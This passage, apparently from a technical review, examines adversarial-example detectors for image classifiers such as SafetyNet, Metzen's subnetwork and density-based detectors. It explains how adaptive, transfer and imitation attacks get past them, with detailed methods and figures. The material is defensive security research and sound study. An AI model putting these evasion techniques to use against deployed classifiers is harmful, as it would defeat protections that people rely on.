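For a successful change, the first term on the right is zero or negative, and the second is at most √(1−ρ²) times the length of δ. Since the left side must be at least a, the length of δ must be at least a / √(1−ρ²). A change of this length in the direction w meets both conditions, so it is the shortest successful change. The detector therefore multiplies the required length by 1 / √(1−ρ²).

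| Cosine ρ | Angle | Growth in the shortest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 90° or more | 1 (no growth) |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1.005 |
| 0.46 | 63° | 1.13 |
| 0.67 | 48° | 1.35 |
| 0.866 | 30° | 2 |
| 0.995 | 6° | 10 |

The row for 0.1 shows how a detector can stop every static attack and still give almost no protection against an adaptive one. A static attacker moves along u, which raises the detector's score slightly, and a slight rise is enough to reject a picture that started just inside the accepted side. An adaptive attacker succeeds with a change only 0.5% larger. Any angle below 90 degrees lets the detector stop these static attacks, but the angle must be far below 90 degrees before the adaptive attacker needs a much larger change.

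The example also favors the defender by putting the clean picture at the detector's boundary. A detector with few false alarms must leave some room between most clean pictures and its boundary, and the attacker can use that room. If the score at 30 degrees can rise by the equivalent of half a unit before the detector rejects the picture, the shortest successful change is about 1.24 units instead of 2. Once the room reaches 0.87 units, the original attack passes unchanged. Adjusting the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore lets in more static attacks and reduces the change an adaptive attack needs.

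### Where real networks differ from the illustration

Real boundaries are curved, which can help either the detector or the attacker. A curved detector boundary might wrap around the clean data and block an attack that a straight one would miss, or it might have a gap close to the original attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how close to linear real networks are. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions. The paper found that a clean picture and its fast-method version lay in different regions, and that there were more regions along the attack's direction than along a random one. It concluded that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which goes somewhat too far, since many short pieces with similar slopes can still form a nearly straight line. But the finding does mean that we can't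 measure ρ at the clean picture and trust the formula all the way to the boundary.

The illustration also has only one wrong class. With nine wrong classes, an attacker who will accept any wrong label can pick the one whose direction raises the detector's score least. The formula applies to L2 distance, and an L-infinity limit changes which route is shortest.

A high ρ is also hard to combine with a useful detector. If the two boundaries were straight and parallel, with ρ equal to 1, no change could fool both the classifier and the detector. But the detector would reject everything on the far side of the class boundary, including clean pictures of the other class. A useful detector has to accept those pictures, so its accepted region must extend to both sides of the class boundary.

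The two-dimensional boundary-tilting example shows how a detector might still do well. The class boundary lay 0.16 units from a clean input at (1, 0), and the detector rejected anything more than 0.01 from zero in the second coordinate. To stay inside that strip, an attacker must move the first coordinate almost all the way to zero, a distance of about 0.94 units. The detector therefore makes the attacker move about six times as far, which nearly undoes the harm done by the tilt. This works because the data vary little in only one direction, and the detector checks that direction. Photographs have thousands of such directions, and a detector that checks some of them may leave others open to the attacker. Experiments are needed to show how well a trained detector covers them.

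### The tests on handwritten digits

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the designs of Grosse and Gong for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained both on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Grosse's design detected 98.5% of new static attacks of the same kind, and Gong's detected 98%. Grosse's design also gave the correct digit for half of the attacks it missed, so a static attacker succeeded against it less than 1% of the time. Both designs caught targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, even when trained only on untargeted ones. So Carlini and Wagner confirmed the advocates' static results on digits with a stronger attack than the advocates had used.

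They then attacked each classifier and its detector together, and every attack succeeded. The average L2 change was 2.05 on the unprotected model, 2.26 with Grosse's design and 2.31 with Gong's, increases of 10% and 13%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of 2.05 evenly over a digit's 784 pixels alters each by about 7% of the range from black to white, and a change of 2.31 alters each by about 8%. If the boundaries were straight and clean pictures lay right at the detector's edge, these increases would correspond to a ρ of 0.42 and 0.46. This only translates the increases into ρ, since averages over many curved boundaries don't have a single angle.

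An attack finds an input that fools the system, but not necessarily the nearest one, so the average distances can be larger than the true minimums, both with and without a detector. Carlini and Wagner also used only targeted attacks, and an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong digit could sometimes succeed with a smaller change to the image.

Metzen and colleagues had pointed out that a defender can keep the detector's output hidden. Carlini and Wagner tested how much this kind of secrecy helps by splitting the training data in half. The attacker trained a model on one half, attacked it, and tried the resulting pictures on a second model trained on the other half. Between unprotected models, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.1. When both models had Grosse's extra class, it succeeded just as often, with an average change of 5.3. Carlini and Wagner report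 identical results for Gong's design.

An attacker who doesn't know the exact weights needs a change of 5.1 instead of 2.05. Almost all of this increase comes from not knowing the weights, which would hinder the attacker even without a detector, and the extra class adds only 4%.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the Grosse and Gong detectors did badly even against static attacks. They caught 70% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's pictures but also rejected 40% of clean ones. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, their accuracy would be 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The adaptive attacks worked as they had on digits, and the two detectors increased the average change needed to fool them by less than 5%.

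Carlini and Wagner remark that neither group had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10. This is true of Grosse and colleagues, who did not test on that dataset. Gong and colleagues did, and reported at least 99% accuracy on both clean and adversarial pictures, but they made the adversarial pictures with the fast method.

The subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues followed the same pattern. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it detected simple attacks, the fast method and JSMA, 99% of the time. Against a static Carlini-Wagner attack, it detected 81% and rejected 28% of clean pictures. The drop shows that high detection rates on weak attacks don't carry over to a stronger one, even when the attacker is unaware of the defence.

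When the attack targeted both networks, it defeated the defence completely, according to Carlini and Wagner. The average L2 change rose from 0.169 to 0.227, or by 34%. In the illustration, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.67. The relative increase is larger than on digits, but the initial change was tiny. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, again with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average change grows from about 0.8 to about 1 brightness step per value. Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered pictures from the originals.

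A growth factor of 1.34 is also far below the factor of six in the tilting example. If adversarial pictures leave the data in directions of low variance, the attacker evidently found other ways to leave it that the detector did not cover. Carlini and Wagner also weakened one piece of evidence for the low-variance account. They reproduced Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding that adversarial digits put abnormal weight on the low-ranked principal components, and traced it to the edges of the pictures. The border pixels of an MNIST digit are almost always zero, so they have almost no variance, and an attack that changes them even slightly is easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary pictures.

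The border may also have helped the neural detectors reach 98% on digits, though Carlini and Wagner did not test this. If it did, that would explain why the detectors caught so many static attacks on MNIST but hindered the adaptive attacker so little, since that attacker can leave the border unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner also tested transfer between separately trained versions of Metzen's detector, with an attacker who knew the classifier. Pictures made to pass one detector also passed the other 84% of the time, rising to 98% when they increased the average change to the pictures by a further 28%. However, they report these figures for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They had noted earlier that the detector is claimed to be robust only on CIFAR-10, because it takes its input from a type of network not usually used for digits. They don't explain the switch, so the figures are weak evidence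 about how well a hidden detector would protect a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Carlini and Wagner studied ten detection methods and ranked those that used a second neural network, or extra network layers, as the least effective. All ten failed against an adaptive attacker, but some forced the attacker to change the image more. On digits, a method that measures how much the classifier's answers vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off raised the average change needed to evade detection to 3.68, and one based on density estimates raised it to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the method with random switching made the necessary change about five times as large, though it was still imperceptible. The neural detectors added much less distance on digits than these two methods, but more than blurring the picture before classifying it, which added none. The comparison therefore gives only limited support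 to the view that neural detectors have a particular weakness beyond the general difficulty of detection.

Later work has taken the point about static tests into account. *GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a way to transfer detectors between networks, notes that adaptive attacks have often bypassed detectors that looked reliable. Its evaluation ends with attacks on the classifier and detector together.

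### The advocates' reply

Grosse and colleagues conceded in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation, like Carlini and Wagner's, defeat the extra class, but added that such attacks take more computation. The extra computation matters to an attacker who needs to alter millions of inputs quickly, but much less to one who wants to get a single face or malware file through and can prepare it in advance.

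Grosse and colleagues also found a larger increase in the changes an attack needed. On Android malware, their JSMA attack had to change 5.8 features of an app on average, up from 2.3 without the defence. This 2.5-fold increase is well above anything Carlini and Wagner measured for the neural detectors. But JSMA is a weak attack, and a stronger one might have needed fewer changes.

Advocates can also question whether Carlini and Wagner tested Metzen's design at its best. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very difficult to train and sensitive to the settings, so a better version may exist. They attached it to an early part of the classifier, as Metzen and colleagues had done for most attacks. But Metzen and colleagues got their best results against DeepFool from a later layer, and DeepFool, like the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for a small change. Attaching the detector later might have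 improved on Carlini and Wagner's result of 81% detection at 28% false positives. There is less reason to expect it to have stopped the adaptive attack, which can follow the gradient through any layer.

Metzen and colleagues proposed two versions of their detector, a plain one trained on static attacks and one hardened by training on adaptive attacks. The most important reply to Carlini and Wagner is that they appear to have attacked only the plain one. They write that they trained the detector "identically to Gong's defense", which means on a fixed set of adversarial pictures made in advance, and they don't mention the hardened version or its training procedure.

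The plain detector's accuracy had already fallen close to chance in Metzen and colleagues' own adaptive test, where an L-infinity limit let each pixel value change by at most one brightness step. Carlini and Wagner added a stronger attack and measured how little extra change it needs. Their claim to have defeated every method they studied holds for the version of the detector they built, but it can't be extended to the hardened detector, which kept an accuracy above 70% in Metzen and colleagues' test.

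Hardening doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a separate verifier on attacks aimed at both it and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with about 5.5% of clean pictures rejected, 57% of adversarial examples still got past it under the L-infinity limit used in training. Under an L2 limit, which the training had not covered, 96% got past it. The L2 limit also allowed larger changes, up to an L2 distance of 3.0, compared with about 1.7 for the largest L-infinity change in training. Some of the difference may therefore come from the size of the changes rather than their kind.

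## The case for detectors built on discrete codes or stored examples

A hardened detector is still a neural network, so an attacker can follow its gradient. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth tried to remove that gradient. They had found that adaptive attacks easily defeated the subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues, and they blamed its "quite well behaved" gradients. Their own detector, SafetyNet, also takes a classifier's late activations as input, but it reduces them to coarse codes and compares each code with stored examples.

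### How SafetyNet works

SafetyNet quantises the output of each rectified linear unit in the chosen layer, recording only which range the output falls in. One threshold gives two levels, and three give four. With a single threshold at 0.5, for example, the activations (0.2, 0, 0.6, 3.2) become the code (0, 0, 1, 1). For ImageNet, Lu and colleagues took the codes from the 4,096 units in the last hidden layer of the classifier VGG19.

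A support vector machine then classifies the code. This kind of classifier keeps some of its training examples and compares each new input with them. With a radial kernel, the score of a code c is

f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here the cᵢ are the stored codes, some from clean pictures and some from adversarial ones. The label yᵢ is +1 for one kind and −1 for the other, αᵢ is a learned weight, and b is a constant. The sign of f decides whether the detector accepts the picture. Each stored code moves the score towards the sign of its own label, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly this influence fades with distance.

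For two-level codes, the squared distance is the number of entries that differ. The table shows the influence of one stored code with weight 1, and the length of that influence's gradient with respect to c, for two example widths.

| Entries that differ | Influence, σ = 1 | Gradient, σ = 1 | Gradient, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 0.12 |
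| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.05 |

At σ = 1, the gradient has practically vanished when just 100 entries (2.4% of a 4,096-entry code) differ. At 400 differing entries, a computer using single precision would round it to zero. This is why *SafetyNet* describes a detector with a small σ as having "essentially no gradient" unless the attacker's code is already very close to a stored one.

Quantisation adds a second obstacle. If a unit's activation rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the code doesn't change, so the gradient through that step is zero, though it is undefined at the threshold where the code jumps. An attacker who computes the detector's gradient with respect to the picture therefore gets zero almost everywhere, whatever the width of the kernel.

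The detector still has a decision boundary in the space of pictures, where an activation crosses a threshold and the code flips from one the detector accepts to one it rejects. The design makes this boundary harder to find by gradient descent, but that alone doesn't move the nearest misclassified picture that the detector accepts any farther from the clean picture.

### The hypothesis about activation patterns

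Lu and colleagues had another reason to expect the detector to work, which was their hypothesis that attacks succeed by producing patterns of late activations that differ from those of natural pictures. If so, an attacker who avoided unusual patterns would also fail to change the label.

In their explanation, a network of rectified linear units divides the input space into many small regions, far more than there are training pictures. Most regions therefore contain no training pictures, and training does little to limit the activations there. An attacker can move a picture into an empty region where some activations are large enough to change its label. Clean test pictures almost never fall in such regions, which would explain how a classifier can be accurate and still have adversarial examples. As the picture moves, it crosses many borders between regions, and some unit switches on or off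 at each one, so the final pattern of active units should look unusual.

To support this, Lu and colleagues built a function from rectified linear units that is zero everywhere except in a small chosen region. This proves that a network can contain such regions, but not that trained networks do or that attacks exploit them.

Even if attacks usually produce odd patterns, a code might not record the difference that changes the classifier's answer. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, the score for "dog" equals the first activation, and the score for "cat" equals the second. Activations of (3, 0.6) give "dog" and activations of (0.6, 3) give "cat", but with a threshold at 0.5 both have the code (1, 1), so the detector can't distinguish them. Dividing each activation into four levels instead of two could separate this pair, but differences within a level would still be lost. In a real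 network, an attacker would have to produce the required activations with a small change to the picture, which may or may not be possible.

The supplement to *SafetyNet* contains evidence of such a weak spot. Lu and colleagues found adversarial examples harder to detect when the classifier had low confidence in the wrong label. DeepFool, which stops just across the class boundary, often produced such examples. It also did better on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-10, with ten. They suspected that having so many classes let it exploit local errors without causing strange activations. The attack became much weaker when they required it to push the correct label out of the classifier's top five. The hypothesis therefore seems to fit large moves into another class better than the smallest moves that change a label.

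### Familiar and unfamiliar static attacks

Lu and colleagues compared SafetyNet's results on CIFAR-10 with those published for the subnetwork. The attacks were the fast method, the L2 and L-infinity versions of the iterative method, and the L2 version of DeepFool. When SafetyNet was trained and tested on the same attack, it performed about as well as the subnetwork, so quantisation evidently removed little of the information a detector needs for these attacks.

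They then trained both detectors on the L-infinity iterative attack and tested them on the other attacks. SafetyNet kept more of its accuracy than the subnetwork, and its loss on ImageNet was also relatively small. They attribute this to the coarseness of the codes, which leaves the support vector machine fewer subtle but irrelevant features to learn. This is plausible, but they changed both the input and the type of classifier, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

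The formula doesn't guarantee that the detector rejects unfamiliar inputs. When an input's code is far from every stored code, f is close to b, so the detector gives all such inputs the same answer, which depends on the sign of b. Lu and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs on a second task, in which a classifier decides whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. They used kinds of fake that were not in the training data, such as heavily compressed pictures and computer renderings. Two SafetyNet detectors together rejected between 48% and 88% of the fakes that the classifier had classified as real, depending on the kind. The 48% figure comes from a set of only 30 pairs.

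### Adaptive attacks on the scene test

The main test of SafetyNet against adaptive attacks uses the same task. The attacker could change only the depth map. The table gives the percentage of fake pairs that the classifier labeled real and the detector did not flag. The last row is for three detectors on different layers, any one of which could reject a pair.

| System | No attack | Static gradient attack | Adaptive gradient attack |
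|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 16.3 | 32.8 | no detector to target |
| With the subnetwork | 8.4 | 13.4 | 26.3 |
| With SafetyNet on one layer | 9.7 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| With SafetyNet on three layers | 8.4 | 8.4 | 13.2 |

The static attack gained almost nothing against SafetyNet. The adaptive attack gained 6.6 percentage points against the one-layer version, compared with 17.9 against the subnetwork. Without an attack, each detector rejected around 10% of the real pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

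Because the true gradient is useless, Lu and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of the detector. They replaced the quantisation steps with gradual slopes and widened the kernel. Widening helps because at σ = 5, even a code with 100 differing entries has a usable gradient (see the last column of the kernel table). But this is the gradient of the smoothed detector, and the real one may still catch an input that fools it. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that smoothing can misrepresent SafetyNet considerably, and they thought this was why their attacks failed.

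Their transfer attacks, which used adversarial examples made on other networks, cast doubt on how thorough this search was. One got 17.2% of fakes past both versions of SafetyNet, slightly more than the direct adaptive attack did. The gap is much larger for the opposite error, in which a real scene passes as fake. Against one-layer SafetyNet, the direct attack caused this error for 3.7% of real pairs, while a transfer attack caused it for 27.2%.

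An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples, so 3.7% can't be the worst case. The transfer attack may have made larger changes, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Against the classifier alone, the same transfer attack did worse than the direct one (40.3% versus 55.3%). It is more likely that SafetyNet had far more undetected errors than the direct search could find.

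### Adaptive attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The supplement to *SafetyNet* compares the two detectors under adaptive attack on ImageNet. It also adds a confidence rule that rejects a picture if the second-highest class probability is more than half the highest. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that the classifier mislabelled and the system accepted.

| Adaptive attack | SafetyNet | Subnetwork | SafetyNet with confidence rule | Subnetwork with confidence rule |
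|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 25 | 71 | 23 | 53 |
| L2 | 26 | 36 | 15 | 27 |
| Fast | 13 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepFool | 45 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepFool, outside the top five | 30 | 42 | 16 | 22 |

SafetyNet does better in every row, but on CIFAR-10 the results are mixed. Without the confidence rule, the L2 attack got past SafetyNet 19% of the time and the subnetwork 12% of the time. The fast attack got past SafetyNet 7% of the time and the subnetwork 2% of the time. SafetyNet did much better only against DeepFool, which got past it 22% of the time and past the subnetwork 96% of the time. If well-behaved gradients were the subnetwork's main weakness, one would expect it to do worse than SafetyNet against all these attacks.

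The subnetwork's results also suggest that the attacks were weak. Only 12% of the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 defeated the subnetwork, which Carlini and Wagner defeated completely on the same dataset. In about 60% of the cases, the classifier still labeled the attacked picture correctly. A tighter limit on the size of the change could explain part of the difference from Carlini and Wagner's result. Even so, an attack's failure against SafetyNet is weak evidence of robustness if the attack also usually fails against a detector that others have broken.

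The supplement also wrongly states that Metzen and colleagues tested only static attacks on their subnetwork. This suggests that Lu and colleagues compared SafetyNet with the plain subnetwork, not the hardened one.

The confidence rule accounts for most of the success against DeepFool on ImageNet. It is a sensible addition because it catches the pictures near a class boundary that the codes miss. It also rejects about 11% of clean ImageNet pictures and, with a stricter threshold, about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

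However, the attacks don't seem to have targeted the rule. The classifier mislabels the same share of pictures with and without it, so Lu and colleagues evidently applied the rule after the adversarial examples were made. The ratio of the top two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, and a ratio of one half corresponds to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Setting κ to that value makes the Carlini-Wagner attack aim for this gap. Lu and colleagues would reply that the codes detect more confident examples more easily, but they did not test an attack designed both to pass the rule and to evade the detector.

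### The objection from gradient masking

Lu and colleagues called their method "gradient obfuscation" and considered it robust. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave reasons to distrust this approach. A defence causes gradient masking when it has no useful gradients for making adversarial examples, even though such examples may still exist. Athalye and colleagues call the gradients obfuscated when the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. Quantisation fits their category of shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect because a step in the computation isn't differentiable.

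"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers fully defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. Their general point is that an attacker can use an approximate direction instead of the true gradient, as long as it is right often enough and the attacker checks the results against the real system.

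Athalye and colleagues did not test SafetyNet. The closest of the nine defenses they examined is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a discrete code before the classifier processes it. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. A second version had some real protection because its designers had also trained it on adversarial examples. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than the 47% of a classifier that used adversarial training without the code.

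Lu and colleagues had also used a smooth approximation, but apparently less effectively. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to compute its output and used the approximation only for the gradient. When they used the approximation for both, the attack worked far less well or not at all. Lu and colleagues describe a search on a smoothed detector, which resembles this weaker variant.

One warning sign that Athalye and colleagues list is that an attack without access to the model's gradients outperforms one with access. SafetyNet's transfer results show this sign. This is what one would expect if SafetyNet hides adversarial examples more than it removes them, though it isn't proof, particularly as the sizes of the changes may differ.

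Lu and colleagues also argued that the attacker's problem is hard in principle, but they showed this only for the worst case, not for typical pictures. The detector would have to accept an adversarial example with the same code as a clean picture, so an attacker could search for one. Lu and colleagues showed that the inputs with a given code can form several separate regions, and concluded that the search is intractable. Attackers have no guarantee of finding the best ordinary adversarial example either, yet they routinely find ones that are good enough.

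A defender might still value a detector that slows attacks, as Grosse and colleagues do. Athalye and colleagues reject attack time as a measure of robustness, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Density-based detection

The nearest relative of SafetyNet that has faced a strong adaptive attack is the density-based detector of Feinman and colleagues, one of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner studied. It also compares late activations with stored examples through a radial kernel. For a picture that the classifier labels t, it takes the average

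(1/N) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

over the N training pictures s with label t, where h(x) stands for the activations of the last hidden layer. A low average means that the picture lies far from the usual examples of its class, and the detector rejects it. Unlike SafetyNet, the method uses no adversarial examples, learned weights or quantisation.

On MNIST, this detector nearly doubled the average L2 change an attacker needed, to 3.81. Carlini and Wagner said that people begin to notice changes of that size. They considered the method essentially the same as a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which earlier work had found effective on MNIST. So comparing inputs with stored examples can make attacks considerably harder without quantisation, at least on digits.

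But a narrow kernel didn't prevent the attack, in which Carlini and Wagner used the logarithm of the average kernel value. The logarithm of a single kernel value is −‖h(x) − h(s)‖²/σ², which has a clear slope even where the value itself is almost zero. Taking the logarithm doesn't work directly for SafetyNet, whose sum has positive and negative terms, but the attack shows that a tiny gradient can still contain a usable direction.

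Keeping the stored examples secret didn't help either. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender used, succeeded with changes of the same size. This result is relevant to Lu and colleagues' view that SafetyNet is especially hard to fool when the attacker can't see the support vector machine.

On CIFAR-10, the density-based detector failed even against a static attack. Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial examples had a higher estimated likelihood than the original images. When an attack changed a dog's label to "cat", the altered image's activations were typically closer to those of the stored cats than the original image's activations were to those of the stored dogs. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples must produce unusual late activations.

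SafetyNet might still detect such examples, since it is trained on the codes of adversarial examples and can pick up differences that a simple density estimate misses. Lu and colleagues did not test it against the Carlini-Wagner attack, so their results don't show whether it does.

Athalye and colleagues report a similar failure for a detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Lu and colleagues observed the opposite with SafetyNet, so high confidence doesn't always make adversarial examples easier to detect.

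### Independent tests of SafetyNet

No independent test has settled how robust SafetyNet is. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) still describes it as relatively robust to attacks on the classifier and detector together, on the grounds that the attacker must solve a difficult optimisation problem.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) reports the most direct test. Lu and colleagues had not published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues built their own version for MNIST, with four-level codes, a radial kernel and the confidence rule. Their attacker could see the outputs of the classifier and the detector but not their weights. They trained ordinary networks to imitate both outputs, attacked those networks, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the system they had built.

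This attack got past all three parts of the defence for almost every digit tested. The average change was about twice what the same method had needed on an unprotected digit classifier, so SafetyNet may have somewhat increased the change an attacker needs to make. The result fits the gradient-masking objection well, since the attacker never used SafetyNet's own gradient.

Hashemi and colleagues attacked only 100 digits, did not try CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and chose the quantisation thresholds themselves because Lu and colleagues had not explained how to set them. Lu and colleagues had also reported no results on digits. A supporter could therefore argue that a better-tuned SafetyNet on a larger classifier would hold up. But there is little reason to expect MNIST to put a radial kernel at a disadvantage, because the density-based detector did best on digits.

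Evaluating a detector by proof could avoid dependence on any particular attack. Joosse (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, used a solver that either finds an undetected adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. The distance limit was 0.002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a brightness step. The classifier was a small network for digit images, and Joosse added random noise to the images so that detectors could not rely on their black borders.

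Joosse's thesis included a support vector machine as a simplified form of SafetyNet, but left out the quantisation and radial kernel that SafetyNet relies on to hide its gradient. The machine used a linear kernel instead, because the thesis's encoding handles only linear constraints and rectified linear units.

With the detectors attached to the hidden layer, the solver found an undetected adversarial example near 116 of 200 digits for the support vector machine, and near 196 for the larger of two neural detectors. On ordinary tests with the fast method, the support vector machine did worse, with an accuracy of 70% compared with 98% for the neural detector. Joosse suggests that the neural detectors had overfitted to the fast method. The support vector machine also rejected 26% of clean digits, compared with 2% for the neural detector, and a detector that rejects more inputs of every kind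 leaves fewer undetected adversarial examples to find. Even with the support vector machine, more than half the digits had an undetected adversarial example within half a brightness step.

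## The case for training or proving the detector against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that ordinary training does not favour functions that resist small changes. If that is the cause, the neural detectors of 2017 may have failed because they were trained on attacks that targeted only the classifier, not because they were neural networks. A detector could instead be trained on the worst changes an informed attacker could make, or be proved to resist every change within the allowed size.

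### Training on attacks that follow the detector

Metzen and colleagues tried the first approach in the paper that introduced their detector subnetwork. They computed new adversarial pictures for every small batch of training data instead of preparing a fixed set. The attack altered each picture with a probability of one half, using the gradients of the classifier and the current detector. Training on each batch changed the detector's gradients, so a later attack on the same picture gave a different result. They also drew σ, the weight on fooling the detector, at random between 0 and 1, so the training attacks ranged from ones aimed mainly at the classifier to ones aimed mainly at the detector.

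The comparison of the plain and hardened detectors on CIFAR-10 used 11 values of σ and a limit of one brightness step per pixel value. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the plain detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the attacked pictures correctly. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at every σ.

A detector with 70% accuracy still misses many attacks. If clean and adversarial pictures count equally toward that accuracy, the detector catches only 45% of attacks when it rejects 5% of clean pictures, and 60% when it rejects 20%.

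They suggest two reasons for the improvement. Hardening might shrink the areas of the input space where a picture fools both networks. It might also make the areas that fool the detector more irregular, and so harder for attacks based on gradient descent to find. Only the first would protect against an attacker with a better search method, because the second is a form of gradient masking. The experiment can't separate the two, since it tested the detector against the same kind of attack used in training.

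That attack also combined the two gradients rather crudely. With σ below 0.5, the sign of the classifier's gradient determines the direction at every pixel, even one that matters a lot to the detector and hardly at all to the classifier. An attacker who adds the gradients before taking the sign would move such a pixel in the direction of the detector's gradient.

Metzen and colleagues also recognised that training might be unstable, because the detector and the attack adapt to each other and the training data is never fixed. The detector might learn to reject one kind of change, then forget it while learning to reject another, after which the attack could return to the first. They found that training converged stably without careful tuning. Mixing many values of σ may have helped by exposing the detector to different versions of the attack. But stable training only means that the detector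 has settled against this attack, and another attack might still get past it.

### A detector that failed after 25 rounds of retraining

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, also trained a neural detector on attacks aimed at it, with a much worse result. They started from an observation by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that random noise partly undoes the effect of an adversarial change. If an attack has made a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat", adding noise to the picture tends to raise the score for "dog" again.

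Their detector was a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. It took 20 numbers as input: the ten logits that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a picture, and the ten average logits for 256 noisy copies of it. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected all the static attacks that used Carlini and Wagner's loss.

Hosseini and colleagues then built an attack that imitates clean pictures. They calculated the average logits of clean pictures for each predicted class, with and without noise. To make a dog pass as a cat, the attack changes the picture until both sets of logits are close to the averages for cats. This attack reduced the detection rate to 1.6%.

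Next they trained a new detector on these imitations, and it detected 62.7% of new ones. They then added the detector's loss to the attack, which reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. Finally, they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and then training it for five passes on 1,000 of the resulting pictures and 1,000 clean ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it.

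All these figures are for a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that the detector rejected 5% of clean pictures. The final detector rejected a smaller share of attacked pictures than that, so it did worse than a detector that rejected 5% of pictures at random. Retraining had improved detection of an attack that the adaptive attacker no longer used.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that an attacker can always find new examples that evade the classifier and any detector. This goes beyond their evidence, which comes from one type of input and a small network. Their narrower conclusion, that statistics of the logits are not a sound basis for detection, has better support.

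### Why the two hardening experiments differ

The experiments share a data set and a general method, but little else.

| | Hardened subnetwork | Retrained logit detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's input | Activations of a middle layer | 20 numbers based on logits |
| Largest change per pixel value | 1 brightness step | 8 brightness steps |
| Direction of the attack | Weighted sum of two signs | Sign of the combined gradient |
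| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
| New attacks in training | In every batch | 1,000 in each of 25 rounds |
| Accuracy under adaptive attack | Above 70% | About 49% |

The last figure converts the detection rate of 2.9% into accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures.

The detector's input limits what training can achieve. If an attacker can make an altered picture of a dog produce exactly the same 20 numbers as a clean picture of a cat, no detector that reads only those numbers can accept the cat and reject the dog. An attack on the classifier already controls the logits. A middle layer keeps the picture's full resolution, with activations at 1,024 positions, so matching all of them with only a small change to the picture should be much harder.

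Reading a deeper part of the network isn't a reliable defence, though. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe attacks that change a picture until its activations at some inner layer match those of a clean picture from another class. They found these attacks effective against many detectors.

The amount of training differed too. If Metzen and colleagues used their usual 45,000 training pictures, a single pass produced about 22,500 new adversarial pictures, nearly as many as Hosseini and colleagues used in all 25 rounds. With so few new examples, their logit detector may have lagged behind the attack.

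An eightfold larger budget also gives an attacker far more freedom, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's hardened verifier still detected 43% of adaptive attacks under a limit of about eight brightness steps, with a false positive rate similar to the logit detector's. One could test how much each difference matters by attacking the hardened subnetwork with the combined gradient and raising the budget from one step to eight.

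### One detector for each class

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels a picture "dog", the picture goes to the dog detector, which accepts it only if it resembles a genuine picture of a dog.

The dog detector learns from clean dogs and from worst-case changes to everything else. The training is asymmetrical because the attack changes only the pictures from outside the class. For the detector h_k of class k, the objective to minimise is

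average over x outside k of [ max over δ of L(h_k(x + δ), 0) ] + average over x in k of L(h_k(x), 1)

Here L is the loss, and the correct answer is 1 for a genuine member of the class and 0 for anything else. The maximum covers every change δ within the budget.

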